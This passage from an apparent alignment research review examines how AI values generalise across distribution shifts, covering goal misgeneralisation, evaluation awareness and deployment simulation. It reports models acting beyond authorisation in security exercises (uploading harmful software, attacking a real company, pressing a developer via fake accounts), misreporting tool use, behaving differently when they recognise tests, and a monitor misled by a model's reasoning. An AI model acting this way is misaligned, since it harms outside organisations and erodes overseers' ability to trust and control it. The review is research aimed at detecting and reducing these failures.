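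Baines and colleagues compared the two kinds of later training directly. In one model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by RL without written reasoning. The shift between training and test was the same for both methods, because the fine-tuning scenarios in each case were consistent with both following the charter and saving money.

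The material also differed in how directly it addressed the tests. Anthropic's advice and Li, Wichers and colleagues' specification both dealt with the kind of failure their agentic tests measured. The documents in OpenAI's study matched a set of multiple-choice questions, but its agentic tests covered other situations, such as impossible coding problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested for blackmail. OpenAI's aligned version did better than its baseline, and Anthropic's models also improved.

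These studies therefore don't show that value training fades at a fixed rate between chat and agentic work. They also don't support the claim that RL's advantage over SFT grows with the size of the shift, since none of them compares the two methods on the same data across a graded series of shifts. Kutasov and colleagues mention that RL on the same prompts had similar effects to SFT.

#### Finding out what makes agentic work distant

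Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, published in June 2026, at least specifies how each test differs from the training data. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and on single answers to people asking for difficult advice. They then tested it in four ways:

| Test | Several turns? | Agentic? | Main change from the training data |
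|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy for a user with delusions | Yes | No | The user keeps pressing increasingly delusional beliefs |
| Tasks with performance targets | No | Yes | The model has tools and an incentive to break rules |
| Agentic misalignment | Yes | Yes | The model has tools and its autonomy is under threat |
| Conversation with an auditor | Yes | No | The auditor adapts its pressure to the model's answers |

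Fine-tuning on chats improved the results on all four tests, and midtraining improved them on most. The table doesn't rank the tests by their distance from the training data. Ranking them would be hard because a long conversation with a manipulative user and a single task with tools differ from that data in different ways.

Google DeepMind also found that some models became worse at using tools because its training conversations contained no tool use. This could affect any comparison between chat and agentic work. A model that can no longer send email can't send a blackmail email, for example, so it may look safer only because it has lost a skill. In some cases, a model that couldn't use its tools might invent an excuse that looked like a principled refusal. Researchers therefore need to check that a model can still do the harmless parts of an agentic task before they attribute its safe behavior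 to its values.

Developers could find out which change matters most by writing each dilemma in eight versions, covering every combination of three choices: whether the user or the AI faces it, whether the AI has tools, and whether it unfolds over one turn or several. They could train a model on one version and compare it with a baseline on all eight. If most of the training effect disappeared when they added tools, more chat data would be a poor remedy. They could also measure activation distances between the versions in the original model and check whether the training effect is weaker in versions farther from the one used for training.

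## Which constructed shifts resemble deployment

Developers construct the shifts in their tests, while those in deployment come from users, other software and accidents. Both kinds can expose value misgeneralisation, in which a model's skills carry over to the new conditions but the intended values don't. Whether a constructed shift can reveal this failure before release depends on what it changes as well as how much.

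### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

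Langosco and colleagues counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck, as an agent that had lost its skill would have, separately from runs in which it missed the coin and reached the end. They did this because both kinds of failure lower the score. An agent with the wrong goal can also still get the coin often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent ran past coins that weren't in its way, yet it got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

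Moving the coin was a tiny shift by most measures of distance, since the coin looked the same and the training levels had already varied a great deal. The shift was revealing because "go right" and "get the coin" now required different moves. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a substitute goal that fits the training rewards but calls for different behaviour from the intended goal in the test.

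Training rewards may not determine which goal is intended and which is the substitute. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with both "find lines" and "find yellow things", and the designers could have meant either.

### What each construction changes

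For a language model, a new situation can differ from training in four ways that matter for its values:

- The intended value recommends something different from a substitute that also fitted the training data.
- The model can take new actions, such as deleting a file instead of explaining how to delete one.
- More is at stake.
- The model treats the situation as real use instead of a test, or the reverse.

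If a developer trains a model to give honest feedback using only stories that deserve praise, the model could learn either to be honest or to please people. Testing it on business plans or much longer stories won't show which it learned if that work is also good, but testing it on one bad story of the usual length and style could.

| Construction | What it usually changes | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
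|---|---|---|---|
| Topic or domain | The subject | Values that apply only to familiar subjects; habits that are right in one subject and wrong in another | A substitute value that gives the same answers in every subject tested |
| Style or format | Wording and layout | Behaviour that depends on a cue in the format | Cues that nobody thought to try |
| Length | The amount of text or number of steps | Loss of skill; instructions that lose their effect | Wrong priorities that appear only when the model can take new actions |
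| Embedding distance | Whatever the encoder picks up | Gradual weakening of trained behaviour | Opposite recommendations for similarly worded prompts |
| Task | What the user asks for | Values tied to one kind of request | Harm that requires tools |
| Chat to agentic work | Available actions and apparent stakes | Harmful use of tools; conflicts between finishing a task and respecting limits | Behaviour that differs when the consequences are real |

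The shift from chat to agentic work comes closest to the deployment of agents, because it is the only one that regularly changes both the available actions and the apparent stakes. But the company in these agentic tests is fictional, and nobody can get hurt. None of the constructed shifts controls whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

### Recognising a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, moving from testing to deployment is a distribution shift, even if the requests are the same. Signs of a test would then work like the labels in the Alice and Bob experiment.

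Models are fairly good at spotting tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

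Models may distinguish tests from real uses partly by noticing the type of work. Agentic transcripts made up 44% of the real uses but only 24% of the tests, so a model could do better than chance just by labeling short questions as tests. The scores also measure only how well models make this distinction when asked, and don't measure whether they consider it unprompted.

Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it has recognised a test unprompted, but this misses a lot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. In every model, the activations at the best layer separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had recognised a test.

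In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional notes about the kinds of data in a program) more often when a coding request looked like a test. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows only that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them.

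#### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning about being tested changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In the documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

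*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that it had looked safer partly because it recognised the tests, although suppressing features can have other effects.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Developers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that deployed models always behave a little worse than tested ones.

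Anthropic did not fully report how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often stated that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

Adding realistic detail may not keep a model from recognizing an evaluation. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, recognition depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. Developers can avoid inventing tasks by using requests that people have already made.

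### Tests made from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI simulates deployment using real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next answer. A grader model then checks the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic to check their forecasts. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

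GPT-5.2 found the regenerated conversations about as hard to recognise as real ones:

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Regenerated answers | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% |

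This comparison was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier answers in those conversations. An unreleased model would have to continue conversations that contain another model's answers. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that how much a transcript looked like a test depended partly on which model wrote it, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. Using conversations with an older model from the same family should reduce the problem.

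Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, did so in seven of the 13. This is a good reason not to treat tests selected for failure as a sample of deployment.

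For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. If the simulated software had matched the real software perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Measuring the distance between old and new prompts would not have detected the software differences.

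Williams and colleagues also tried public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Using older conversations from a different group of users therefore made the forecasts less accurate, but they were still of some use.

#### Rare failures and new abilities

Real conversations are a poor way to find rare failures because they represent everyday use. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Even if the sample contains no failures, the true rate could be as high as about three in a million (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which could mean many failures for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

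Old conversations also can't show what people will ask for when a model gains new abilities. Splits by month or user group have the same limitation, since they use only requests people have already made.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use, a second model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

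### Treating real systems as a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

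In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and real organisations installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its view after investigating whether the model could have known better.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise a real system, so a lack of skill doesn't explain what it did. Some bias towards "simulated" was reasonable given what Anthropic had told it, but the model never systematically checked whether the systems were real.

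Stronger evidence that the environment was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. At one decision point, Anthropic edited the record to make the surroundings look more real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it continued with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs both before and after the edit. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the original plan in every run, and in 22% of those runs the model still looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

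Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it interacted with the target (69% and 67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Tests graded by realism would therefore have revealed little about this model, because its behaviour depended on authorisation.

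A shift can also develop within a single run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the exercise's limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. Some of the original runs lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a test with a few turns would not have reproduced these conditions.

#### A replication that can't settle the question

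Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. These results show that the newer models will do things in a simulation that would be harmful in reality, but they don't show how the models would behave if the systems were real.

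A similar disagreement arose from a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

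### Varying what looks irrelevant

Developers who can't predict which shifts will occur can try to make training broader. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes two ways to do this. The first is to add new kinds of decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model outside its developer's control. The second is to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the setting, the prompt's length and how much the model may reason before answering.

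The argument for the second is that developers often don't know which details a model relies on. The coin's position probably looked irrelevant to the goal of getting the coin, yet the agent learned to rely on it. If a detail varies independently of the right answer, a model that relies on it will lose reward in training. This is why random command names helped in the Sokoban experiments.

Training doesn't have to cover every coin position if it makes the intended goal easier to learn than the substitute goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to seek it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

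Anthropic has some evidence of this for language models. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a more diverse set of alignment exercises, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Other differences in training may explain part of the improvement, and the test was itself a simulation.

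The main objection is that no finite set of shifts covers deployment. Twenty details with two options each can combine in more than a million ways, and real situations have many more details. The coin experiments don't fully answer this objection, because the researchers knew which detail to vary. Even then, the detail sometimes had to vary widely. In a maze where the reward was always near one corner, the agent kept relying on location until the researchers spread the reward over quite a large area.

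Developers also can't safely vary whether a harmful action has real victims. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. More varied simulations could teach a model to respect limits in all of them, but they would still be simulations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* raises the further concern that a strong reasoner trained to reach particular conclusions about its own goals might eventually reject those conclusions if the rest of its training rewards something else.

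Anthropic also monitors its models while they work, so it doesn't have to foresee every situation. But monitors can make the same mistake as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.
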